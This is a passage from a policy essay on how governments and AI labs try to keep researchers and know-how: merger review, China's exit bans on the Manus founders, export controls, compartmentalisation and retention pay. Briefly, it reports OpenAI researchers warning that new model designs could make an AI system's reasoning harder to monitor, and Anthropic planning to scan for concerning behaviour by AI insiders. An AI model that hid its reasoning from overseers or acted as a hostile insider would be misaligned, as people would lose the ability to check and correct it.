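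Nvidia's spokesman defended the Groq deal partly as a matter of workers' freedom "to pursue their dreams". This argument has some force when the staff want to move, but less when a few executives negotiate a deal that decides what happens to everyone else. The employees who stay may find that their company has lost its leaders and its purpose.

A review triggered by a fixed number is also easy to avoid. If the law covered anyone who hired half of a company's researchers within six months, a buyer could hire 40% and wait before hiring more. The CMA uses no fixed number, and UK law lets it treat linked steps over two years as one event. American agencies can also look at linked payments together. Edwards had paid just under $117 million for a heart-device company, below the $119.5 million filing threshold, and had promised to invest $25 million in Genesis, a company on the other side of the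 deal. The government alleged that the investment was part of the price. The companies paid the penalty without admitting this.

However, authorities can link the steps only if they can find a connection between them. The CMA could demand the licence, waiver and board papers that Microsoft's payments to Inflection left behind. A buyer that paid the old company nothing and recruited ten people over a year would leave only ten employment contracts. Those hires would look much like the xAI employees' moves to OpenAI, over which xAI sued unsuccessfully. So a strict rule might lead buyers to stop paying the companies whose teams they take.

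Review could also hurt the staff of a company that is running out of money. US law lets a failing company sell to a competitor under strict conditions. The company must show a grave probability of failure and little hope of recovery through bankruptcy, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), and it must have looked for a buyer that raises fewer concerns. The FTC applied this standard in 2026 to Fairfield Medical Center, an Ohio hospital that lost more than $37 million in a year. The hospital began looking for a buyer in autumn 2024, dropped its first choice under pressure from the FTC, and announced a sale to another buyer in September 2026. Two commissioners warned that "financial distress is not a blank check," according to The Legal 500's *US M&A Activity* (2026).

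A hospital can survive a two-year search for a buyer because its buildings and most of its patients stay where they are. An AI lab's researchers would not wait that long. They could still resign and take other jobs during a review, but the review could delay the one offer that kept the team together and paid the shareholders something. The team might be gone before the authority approved a buyer.

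The CMA avoided this problem because UK law does not require companies to wait for approval, and the Inflection staff were already working at Microsoft when the inquiry opened. But if the CMA had objected, it would probably have had few remedies. An authority can make a company sell a factory, but it can't make employees go back to their old employer. It could cancel the licence or temporarily forbid further recruitment. China went further in 2026, when it stopped the founders of the start-up Manus from leaving the country while it reviewed their company's sale to Meta.

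### The enterprise test in a special share

A government that held a special share in a lab could borrow the CMA's test. The share might require the government's consent for any agreement that helps one employer take over staff who together amount to an enterprise. Because the test sets no minimum headcount, it could cover a group like Character.AI's founders and researchers, who were a minority of the company but perhaps its most important staff.

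The enterprise test would make a poor trigger on its own. Under the U.S. Steel charter, an act that requires the government's consent is void without it, so the company needs to know in advance which acts those are. The CMA took more than five months from the announcement to decide whether Inflection's staff amounted to an enterprise. Its evidence included internal documents from both companies and what the team did after joining Microsoft. A lab's directors would not have that evidence when they signed a licence. They would need a simpler trigger, such as a set number of researchers leaving for the same employer within a year, with the enterprise test to catch attempts to avoid it.

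Either trigger would bind only the lab. Suppose the government had held such a share in Inflection. It could have stopped Inflection from granting the licence and the waiver, but Microsoft, which had not agreed to the share's terms, could still have made the job offers. Its new staff would then have faced the risk of a lawsuit, which the licence was meant to remove. In California that risk is fairly small for people who take no files. Microsoft might have hired the team anyway, and Inflection would then have lost its staff without receiving the reported $650 million.

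The veto would be stronger where the hirer needs the licence. Nvidia could hardly have used Groq's chip designs without permission, however many of Groq's engineers it employed. Know-how about training models is easier to use without a licence.

A special share might also give the government some unintended influence over the hirer. Microsoft obtained its waiver from Inflection's shareholders as well as from Inflection. A hirer that wanted equally complete protection when recruiting from a lab with a special share would need the government to sign, and the government could set conditions, such as a limit on further recruitment. The government would have no such influence over a hirer willing to do without the waiver.

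A government needs a law that applies directly to hirers, as merger law does, to bind a company that hires a lab's researchers but wants nothing from the lab itself. The CMA could demand documents from Microsoft because Microsoft does business in the UK. But if a foreign lab with no British customers recruited a few London researchers one at a time and signed nothing with their employer, it would probably be beyond the reach of both the government's veto share and the CMA.

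## The case for state permission to leave: China's travel controls and milder forms elsewhere

Even when a government can't use a veto share or merger law to stop a foreign lab from hiring a researcher, it can restrict the researcher's travel if the job requires leaving the country. In 2026 China began applying travel controls to leading AI staff at private companies.

Exit approval requires people with sensitive knowledge to get official permission before they travel or move abroad. Its supporters think a country's strength in AI depends on a small number of people, whom they regard as strategic assets. They want the state to restrict these people before they leave, because employers can waive their own restrictions and courts have little power over someone who already lives abroad.

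Exit approval also does not restrict the moves between neighbouring companies that Gilson thought benefited a region. A researcher in Hangzhou who needs permission to fly to California can still leave Alibaba for DeepSeek, which is based in the same city.

Beijing has given reasons only for the controls it has published. When it issued new border rules in July 2026, officials said some people had left the country improperly and then illegally transferred technology abroad, endangering China's industrial and technological security, according to a translated question-and-answer text from the financial news service Zhitongcaijing (2026). Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, offered a simpler reason in Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*. He said American companies were offering "sport star salaries", so China naturally wanted to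 stop its talent from leaving.

### Manus and its founders

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user. Butterfly Effect, a company founded in Beijing in 2022, launched it in March 2025, and Chinese state media praised it as a symbol of national innovation. Within months the company laid off dozens of staff in Beijing and Wuhan and moved its core team to Singapore. AFP's *Caught between great powers* (2026) cites a person with knowledge of the company who said the main reason was an American investigation into Benchmark, the investment firm that had led its latest funding round. The United States restricts investment in Chinese AI companies, and these restrictions may have helped push the team out of China.

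On 29 December 2025, Meta announced that it was buying Manus, for a reported $2 billion, and that the team would join its AI division. In early March 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing. After the meeting, officials told them they could not leave the country, according to FrenchWeb's *La Chine interdit de sortie de territoire les fondateurs de MANUS*, which cited the *Financial Times*. The authorities had brought no formal charges, and the two men could travel freely inside China.

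On 27 April the office that reviews foreign investments for security risks prohibited the purchase under rules in force since 2021 and ordered the parties to unwind it. Max Liu, an industry analyst, told AFP that in Beijing's eyes selling home-grown talent and technology to an American giant would have "set a bad precedent".

Meta complied. Manus's earlier investors, including the Chinese internet group Tencent, planned to buy the company back together with its managers for about what Meta had paid, according to RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA*. Benchmark would not take part. Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound* reported that Manus announced on 1 September that it was independent again. A source told Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026) that the authorities had lifted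 the founders' exit bans, and both founders had already appeared at a Manus event in Singapore in September. In October the company raised more than $500 million. Earlier press reports had valued it at $4 billion, twice Meta's price, according to Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars* (2026).

The bans lasted about half a year and ended once the sale had been undone. They seem to have served mainly to put pressure on the sale, since the founders went back to running their company from Singapore. They also worked only because Xiao and Ji had gone to Beijing when officials called them. A founder who had stayed in Singapore would have been much harder to hold, and the next founder summoned may well stay there.

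No one has reported that the government held a veto share, and it didn't need one. It could use its foreign investment law to undo the purchase and its border controls to stop the sellers from leaving the country. But it could not recover everything. By the time of the order, Meta had owned Manus for four months and had built it into its advertising systems, so some of Meta's engineers had presumably learned how the product worked.

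### Travel approval at private companies

China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state-owned firms. Its state secrets law requires people in classified posts to get permission to go abroad, and this requirement continues for a set period after they leave. AI staff at private companies had more freedom, though some had to report foreign trips. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States but had not forbidden it.

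In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that Chinese agencies had begun to require some AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before any trip abroad. According to the report, carried by The Straits Times as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, officials choose people, including founders, researchers and executives, for their importance to the country and not just for their rank or employer. *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026) cites a report by the technology news site The Information that some DeepSeek staff also had to hand in their passports.

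Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* reported on 28 September that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now also need permission, even for short trips. Bloomberg's sources did not know whether this applied to every listed person's family, but said Beijing planned to add more people to the list. A founder on an approved trip is less likely to stay abroad if their family may be unable to follow.

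These accounts come from anonymous sources. The industry ministry did not answer Bloomberg's questions, nor did Alibaba or DeepSeek when the first report appeared. No published text sets out who goes on the list, how long they stay on it or how they can appeal. Several news organisations have repeated the claim about Alibaba and DeepSeek, but they mostly cite the same Bloomberg report, so the repetition adds little confirmation.

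### What the September rules say

The rules that took effect on 15 September 2026 were published as State Council Order No. 841, signed by Premier Li Qiang. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) describes them as a measure to standardise border administration. Most of their nineteen articles deal with matters such as travel warnings, false visa applications and the agencies that arrange travel documents.

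Article 4 contains the part that matters to researchers. In the Chinese text and translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), the commerce ministry and other central departments may bar a Chinese citizen from leaving if two conditions hold:

- The person has broken rules on export control, technology imports and exports, or similar matters.
- The breach may endanger the country's industrial or technological security.

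The same article allows exit bans of six months to three years for people who obtained travel documents by fraud or committed offences against national security while abroad. It sets no time limit for technology cases, so those bans could in principle last indefinitely.

Article 6 requires officials to tell the person in writing why they cannot leave and how to challenge the decision. But officials may skip the notice if it could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University, said in ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026) that the authorities define national security so broadly that a person could easily lose these protections.

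Article 4 does not require researchers who have broken no rule to ask permission before travelling, and it does not mention relatives. Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, read it as forbidding a ban based only on someone's occupation or employer. The approval system that Bloomberg described, which Bloomberg treats as separate from Article 4, applies to people because of who they are. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese body that advises exporters on trade controls, reads Article 4 more broadly than Song and Guan, as a clear basis for exit bans like the one on Xiao even where nobody has broken a specific export law.

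Other Chinese rules make it easier to commit a breach. Under regulations on outbound investment that took effect on 1 July, sending technical staff abroad or training people across borders can count as exporting technology, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). Since 2020, China has also restricted exports of some AI technology, including the kind of recommendation system behind TikTok. RTP reports that China is considering adding AI agents. If it does, a start-up that moved its agent team to Singapore without a licence might break the export rules, and its engineers might then face exit bans under Article 4.

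It is less clear whether an engineer who simply resigns and takes a job abroad has exported anything. The government had issued no guidance on this when National Law Review published *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* (2026). Song and Guan advise companies to check for export problems before an employee joins a foreign competitor, and to take particular care with certain staff, including AI researchers.

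### Narrower rules in democracies

Democracies also restrict people with sensitive knowledge, but they mostly limit what those people may share or whom they may work for, and leave them free to travel.

#### American export controls

Under US export regulations, a company that shows controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States has exported it to that person's country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. An American chip company that employs a Chinese engineer on a work visa may need a government licence before she can see certain designs. It needs no licence for a permanent resident, because the rule treats permanent residents like citizens. The regulations also cover speech, so an engineer who moves to Shanghai and explains a controlled process to a new employer has exported it, even if she carried no documents.

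The weak point for AI is the list of controlled technology, which covers many aspects of chip design and manufacture but does not appear to name the methods for training a general-purpose model. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, but not a researcher's knowledge of how to produce them. That May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

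In October 2022 the Commerce Department went further for chips by requiring American citizens and permanent residents, wherever they live, to get a licence before supporting the production of advanced chips in China. The rule applies even if their work uses no American secrets. The *Wall Street Journal* counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of listed Chinese chip companies at the time. One was Gerald Yin, founder of the toolmaker AMEC. AMEC's annual report for 2024 gave his nationality as Chinese, although earlier reports had given it as American. Someone who changes citizenship can escape much of the rule.

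That rule does not cover an American who joins a Chinese AI lab, unless the work supports chipmaking or something else the regulations cover, such as military intelligence. In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a much wider ban, which would forbid Americans to help develop AI in China and apply the criminal penalties in export law. Congress has not passed it. If Linwei Ding had moved to Shanghai without Google's documents, no American exit rule would have stopped him.

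#### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan comes closest to exit approval. Since a 2022 change in the law, people who work on core technologies with substantial government funding have needed approval to visit mainland China, but not other places. The requirement lasts for three years after they leave the work, and it does not apply to engineers whose projects had no government money. Violators face fines of up to NT$10 million, roughly $300,000. The government's first list of core technologies, from December 2023, included chipmaking processes at 14 nanometres and below but did not include training AI models.

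Taiwan also acts against the companies that recruit its engineers. Mainland firms need permission to operate or recruit there. In March 2025 investigators said that eleven Chinese companies had been poaching staff illegally. They accused one of them, SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, of using a company registered in Samoa as a front. Like merger review, this approach restricts the hiring company, and it can cover one engineer as easily as a team. But investigators can act only against recruiters with some presence in Taiwan.

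South Korea relies more on contracts. A 2022 law on strategic industries, which include chips, displays and batteries, lets companies designate key engineers and sign agreements with them that limit moves to foreign competitors. Companies that fear a leak can ask the government for information about a designated engineer's trips abroad. South Korean courts will also enforce ordinary non-competes, though slowly. An SK Hynix engineer who knew the company's high-bandwidth memory chips, which AI processors need, resigned in July 2022 and later joined the American chipmaker Micron, despite having promised not to join a competitor for two years. In February 2024 a Seoul court barred him from working for Micron and set a penalty of ten million won a day, but by then only about five months of the restriction remained.

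#### Security clearances

Americans with security clearances sign an agreement never to disclose the classified information they learn, even after they resign. Many must also report foreign travel while they hold the clearance, and government employees usually need approval to travel abroad. Former intelligence officers must submit their writing for review before they publish it. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take all the profits from a former CIA officer's book because he had skipped that review, even though the government had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained nothing classified.

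People with clearances can still resign and join any American company. Their duty of secrecy covers only specific information that the government has marked as classified. That includes the small part of AI research done on classified projects, but almost none of the knowledge inside a commercial lab.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Does it reach knowledge of how to train a model? |
|---|---|---|
| China's reported travel approvals | People on an unpublished list, and some of their relatives | Yes |
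| China's September exit bans | Citizens who break technology-export rules | Partly, depending on what the export list covers |
| US deemed export rule | Anyone who shares controlled technology | Mostly no |
| US limit on support for Chinese chipmaking | American citizens and permanent residents | No |
| Taiwan's travel approval | Staff on government-funded core technologies | Apparently not |
| South Korea's strategic-industry contracts | Engineers who sign them | Apparently not |
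| US security clearance | People who accepted one | Only for classified work |

Democracies could extend the controls in the middle rows to AI by adding training methods to their export control lists. Export officials would then have to describe each controlled method precisely enough for a researcher to know what she may not say. Meanwhile, the methods change every few months, and competitors often discover the same ones independently.

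### Freedom of movement

Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights provides that "Everyone shall be free to leave any country, including his own." States may restrict this freedom by law if national security makes it necessary. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it. The UN committee that monitors the covenant said in 1999 that a state may not stop someone from leaving merely for holding state secrets.

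The European Court of Human Rights applied similar reasoning in *Bartik v. Russia* (2006). Bartik had worked for a Soviet and then Russian aerospace company and had access to secrets. After he resigned, the authorities refused him a passport for several years, which kept him from visiting his sick father in Germany. The court ruled that this violated his right to leave. It reasoned that the ban did little to protect secrets, since a person who wanted to betray one could send it abroad without travelling.

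That argument is less convincing for AI know-how, because much of it is tacit. A researcher can email a recipe, but the judgement that comes from years of running experiments is harder to pass on without working beside the people who need it. An exit ban may therefore be better at keeping skill in the country than at protecting secrets. But English and Californian courts treat a worker's skill as the worker's own, so supporters of exit approval have to explain why the state may keep it in the country when the employer may not keep it from a competitor. Remote work also weakens the ban, since a researcher in Hangzhou could advise a foreign lab over video calls.

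### Suspicion by nationality

Controls on people often depend on their citizenship. The deemed export rule makes it more expensive to give a Chinese engineer on a work visa the same access as an American colleague, so a manager may assign her to other work. American law forbids employers to discriminate by citizenship beyond what export rules require, but companies get this wrong. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle claims that its export checks placed unnecessary demands on permanent residents.

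An American version of exit approval would put many researchers born in China under the same suspicion that critics saw in the Justice Department's China Initiative. Applying it to everyone with certain knowledge, whatever their passport, would be fairer but would restrict far more people, most of whom have no plan to leave.

### Leaving before the rule applies

Requiring travel approval only for important people gives ambitious ones a reason to go abroad early. The Straits Times notes that engineers with global ambitions may have to choose between staying home and leaving sooner in their careers. If a young researcher in Beijing thinks she has a 10% chance each year of being put on the list, she would estimate her chance of still being free to travel after five years at 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If she wants to keep the option of working in California, her safest choice is to take the job now,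 while no official considers her important. China would then lose her whole career, including the years when her knowledge would have mattered most.

The list may also discourage people from coming back. Walsh said China had done a "very good job" of attracting AI talent home, but that these trips home might now be "one way journeys". According to Prior, Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, said companies that operate abroad cannot easily replace an engineer who "will not take an overseas job because of an indefinite ban". If Chinese researchers abroad decide not to return, China could lose more know-how through the controls than it keeps. There are no public figures yet on how many have changed their plans.

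Supporters can reply that most leading researchers have families, homes and well-paid work in China, and that few will give those up over travel paperwork. That may be true of established researchers, but it is less persuasive for students, who have less to leave behind and can't know when their work will become important enough to put them on the list.

### The nuclear and defence precedent

Supporters of controls on people also point out that nuclear and defence staff have accepted comparable duties for decades. Under the Atomic Energy Act, Americans who help to produce nuclear material abroad need authorisation from the Energy Department, even if they share only unclassified information. Australia passed a law in 2024 after reports that China had been hiring Western military pilots as instructors. Former Australian defence staff now need permission to work for most foreign militaries and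 governments, and face up to twenty years in prison if they work without it. The law exempts work for the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand.

These laws show that a democracy can bind people after they leave a job, and that people will still take the job. They restrict certain kinds of work but not travel, so a former Australian pilot can go on holiday to Beijing without permission. A similar law for AI might require former frontier researchers to get permission before working for a lab in certain countries. It would be much milder than China's reported controls, but hard to enforce against someone who had moved abroad for good, since prosecutors could usually act only if the researcher came back.

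Nuclear and military staff also knew about the restrictions when they chose the career, and most worked for the state or its contractors. Today's AI researchers joined private companies that had no such arrangement with the government. Congress could apply the duty only to people who join a frontier lab after the law takes effect, which would give them the same choice. But the researchers who already know the most would still be free to go anywhere. If Congress covered them too, it would probably have to announce the rule months in advance, and some of them might leave the country before it took effect.

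## The case for limiting what one person can carry: internal secrecy and retention pay

Non-competes, merger review and exit approval all apply once a researcher is ready to leave and already knows the lab's secrets. A lab can act earlier by limiting how much each researcher learns and by giving researchers reasons to stay.

People who favour this approach expect researchers to change jobs and don't want to stop them. In October 2026 federal agents charged an OpenAI engineer with bugging a conference room. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) reported in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* that researchers think AI companies need tighter controls on what their staff can see. Such controls need no new law, they are legal in California, and the lab pays for them.

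### What the labs do

Compartmentalisation means each employee can see only the secrets their own work requires. OpenAI adopted a version called "information tenting". While it was developing o1, its first reasoning model, staff on the project could discuss it only with colleagues who had clearance, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. OpenAI also kept internal systems offline unless someone had approved a connection. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) adds that OpenAI vetted staff more strictly, and that the changes sped up after the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025.

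In November 2026 Reuters described a more open company, citing five people familiar with its practices. According to the story, which NDTV published as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted repositories, and that its main repository does not contain the model weights. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI protected its most important projects and left most other work open.

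The main repository may once have deterred thieves because it was so large and confusing, but AI agents can now search it. The engineer in the bugging case, Abdulrahman Alfozan, allegedly used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, where a member of the royal family was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* reported that his lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and noted that prosecutors had not charged him with stealing trade secrets. A lab that gives staff such a tool has to apply the same access limits to the tool as to the files it searches.

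OpenAI has a team for insider risk, the danger that employees leak or steal. In 2025 the company dismissed some of the team's members, Zafar reported in *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*. It later listed "insider-risk programs" among its defences, according to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*. In August 2026 it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, one of Reuters' sources said. Its training sessions include the story of a spy who takes a child to a San Francisco playground and makes small talk with an OpenAI parent.

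Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out a more detailed plan. By January 2027, the company aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for "concerning behavior by insiders (both human and AI)". However, every full-time employee gets the unredacted roadmap, including the parts Anthropic withholds from the public to protect intellectual property and avoid helping attackers. The roadmap is meant to get many departments to work together, which would be harder if few people could read it.

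The labs publish little about what they check when someone leaves. Signed statements did not stop Linwei Ding, the Google engineer convicted of theft. Access logs are more useful because they don't depend on the leaver's honesty, but labs also have to remove access that people no longer need. Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher whom OpenAI fired in the autumn of 2026, says she had asked nearly a year earlier to have her access to an executive's email removed, and still had it when she opened a sensitive message by mistake.

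### How many people can know a secret

Suppose that *n* people know a secret and that each leaves within a year with probability *d*, independently of the others. The chance that none of them leaves is

(1 − *d*)^*n*

An annual departure rate *d* of 10% is plausible for leading researchers. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports a count by the data company Zeki that 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors have left DeepMind. The paper appeared in 2021, so on average about 11% of those remaining left each year.

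| People who know the secret | Chance that none leaves, *d* = 10% | Chance that none leaves, *d* = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 77% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 8% |

When the departure rate *d* is small, the result depends almost entirely on *n* times *d*, where *n* is the number of people who know the secret. Cutting *n* from fifty to five therefore protects the secret about as well as cutting *d* from 10% to 1%. A lab can probably restrict a few secrets that tightly, but no plausible pay rise would reduce departures that much.

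Compartmentalisation protects a secret better when the secret has several parts. Suppose that the recipe for a model has ten parts, that a different group of five people knows each one, and that each person has a 10% chance of leaving within the year. Someone among the fifty will almost certainly leave and take one part along. The chance that at least one person leaves a given group is 41%, so the chance that all ten parts get out in the same year is 0.41^10, or about one in 7,500. But somebody has to put the parts together, and if five senior people know all ten, the chance that at least one of them leaves with the whole recipe is again 41%.

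The figure of one in 7,500 is also too optimistic because colleagues often leave together. In the summer of 2026 John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, went from DeepMind to Anthropic, and two fellow AlphaFold researchers soon followed. In August Jeff Dean, Google's chief AI scientist, left with three senior colleagues to start a company called Discovery Loop.

Suppose that in one year out of twenty a large group breaks away, and each of the fifty people has an even chance of joining it. In other years people leave independently at a rate of 7.9%, which keeps the average at 10%. The chance that all ten parts leave in the same year rises from one in 7,500 to about one in 27. The chance that none of the fifty people leaves also rises, from 0.5% to 1.6%, because departures cluster. So a lab that expects group departures should worry more about which combinations of people could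 leave together than about how often people leave.

The model covers only secrets that a lab can divide, not skill at running large experiments, which researchers acquire whichever compartment they work in.

### Publication embargoes

A lab that limits what its own staff know also has to decide what they may publish. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had begun to delay "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. Researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper deserved publication, according to an extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One researcher could not imagine DeepMind now releasing the papers that introduced the transformer. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

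An embargo protects a result only while the people who know it stay at the lab or cannot yet join a competitor. A DeepMind researcher with a six-month non-compete who resigned on the day an embargo began would be free to join a competitor at about the time the paper came out. If the United Kingdom capped non-competes at three months and DeepMind did not lengthen its notice periods, she could join the competitor about three months before publication.

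Embargoes may also push people out. Researchers build their reputations on published work, and many came to DeepMind from universities. Zeki's analysts think the stricter rules may have weakened DeepMind's appeal, because the lab began to do worse in the competition for staff at about the same time. The evidence is weak, since the staff who spoke to Nolan also blamed low morale, Google's position in the AI race and competitors' pay. But an embargo could also help a lab keep people, because competitors find it harder to spot a researcher whose best work is still secret.

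Other start-ups and academics also lose access to the research. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) reported that the chief executive of Iris.ai, a European AI start-up, warned that DeepMind's rules would stifle innovation. Her company benefits from free research, but the labs that now withhold their research benefited from it too.

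### Retention pay

AI labs pay researchers largely in stock that vests, meaning employees earn the right to keep it in stages, often over four years. Someone who resigns two years into a four-year, $4 million grant typically keeps about $2 million and loses the rest. Companies usually make new grants each year so that valued employees always have unvested stock they would lose by leaving.

California allows a company to cancel unvested stock when an employee resigns, but it treats vested pay differently. In *Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley* (1965), the state's Supreme Court refused to let an employer stop a retired worker's pension over his move to a competitor.

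Stock in a private company is hard to sell, so labs also arrange tender offers, in which investors or the company itself buy shares from staff. In October 2025 current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. A tender offer gives people a reason to stay until the next one, but those who sell also have the money to leave. Xuechen Li, for example, allegedly sold shares shortly before he left xAI.

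Vesting terms have become looser as competition for staff has grown. New employees traditionally waited a year, called the cliff, before any stock vested. OpenAI cut its cliff to six months in 2025 and dropped it that December, according to press reports, so recruits could leave early without losing all their stock. The change made hiring easier but gave new employees less reason to stay.

Labs also make counter-offers to people approached by competitors. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta hired several of OpenAI's researchers that summer, and in August OpenAI gave special bonuses to many of its technical staff. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) cites a DeepMind engineer who said Google used large retention and equity bonuses there. Staff said the bonuses had not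 made up for burnout.

Google also has a harder time retaining researchers with its own stock, because its shares already trade publicly, while investors expect OpenAI and Anthropic to seek valuations of more than $1 trillion each when they go public. Suppose a DeepMind researcher has $3 million in unvested Google stock, and a competitor offers her $3 million in its own private stock. If she thinks the competitor's stock is equally likely to triple or to halve, it is worth $5.25 million to her on average. Google would have to raise her grant by 75% to match the offer, and do the same for everyone who shares her optimism. A lab about to go public can also offer to replace whatever a recruit gives up.

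This advantage may not last. After a lab goes public, its employees can usually sell their vested shares within about six months, and its stock is no more of a gamble than Google's. Many early researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic may then be able to afford to leave.

### OpenAI's withdrawn exit terms

OpenAI once used stock that employees had already earned to control what they said after leaving. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing employees risked losing their vested equity unless they signed an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned over safety, refused to sign. He said the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

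Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision allowing it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI this power. Within days OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from their promise not to criticise it, unless the promise was mutual.

These terms did little to protect know-how. Confidentiality agreements already covered the secrets, and someone who signed the terms could still join a competitor the next day. But the terms did discourage former employees from warning the public about safety problems, even if a warning revealed nothing confidential.

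### What secrecy costs

Compartmentalisation slows research because teams can't learn from each other's failures. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had the same problem. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted each scientist to know only what their job required. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, insisted on regular meetings where scientists from different divisions could discuss the whole problem. The physicist Klaus Fuchs attended these meetings while passing secrets to the Soviet Union.

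In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes, mainly to test how much they would reduce productivity, and it planned to start running finished models in isolated environments. Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". If he is right, a lab will tighten access only as far as its competitors do, unless a government requires tighter controls.

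Secrecy can also hide safety problems. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had held back both research showing Google's models performing worse than others and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI fired Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The three had warned colleagues about new model designs that could make an AI system's reasoning harder for people to monitor. OpenAI says it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising concerns. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reported that they deny leaking anything and say they never received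 a written explanation. Outsiders can't easily judge who is right because the information in dispute is secret. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns.

Labs can reduce this risk by letting independent evaluators see what the public can't. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own risk assessment staff. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. But each evaluator is one more person who could leave with a secret. If five employees know a secret and each has a 10% chance of leaving within a year, telling six evaluators who leave at the same rate lowers the chance that nobody leaves that year from 59% to 31%.

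Anthropic told its staff not to share model architectures with METR because of the risk of leaks. Architecture also worried the three OpenAI researchers. METR could state its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could also disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Readers therefore know that important evidence is missing but have to trust METR's judgement of it.

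## How much capability leaves with people

Supporters of free movement and supporters of exit approval disagree about rights, but also about how much capability leaves with a researcher. Keeping researchers in place achieves little if competitors can learn most of what a lab knows from published papers and their own experiments. But if the ability to build a frontier model is mostly skill that people pick up by working together, every researcher who leaves takes some of it with them. Sociologists and economists have studied this question for fifty years in older technologies, where the evidence is better than it is for AI.

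### Copying the TEA laser

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at ordinary atmospheric pressure. Other laboratories trying to build one had reached only about half that pressure. The laser was cheap, and someone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) used it to trace how know-how passes between laboratories. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and interviewed their staff. He later interviewed staff at the North American laboratories that had helped them. He could tell whether a laboratory had acquired the know-how by whether its laser worked.

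Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had one, or exchanged staff with it. People twice tried and failed to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser. Of the twelve transfers Collins mapped, four involved someone moving to another laboratory for a long stay.

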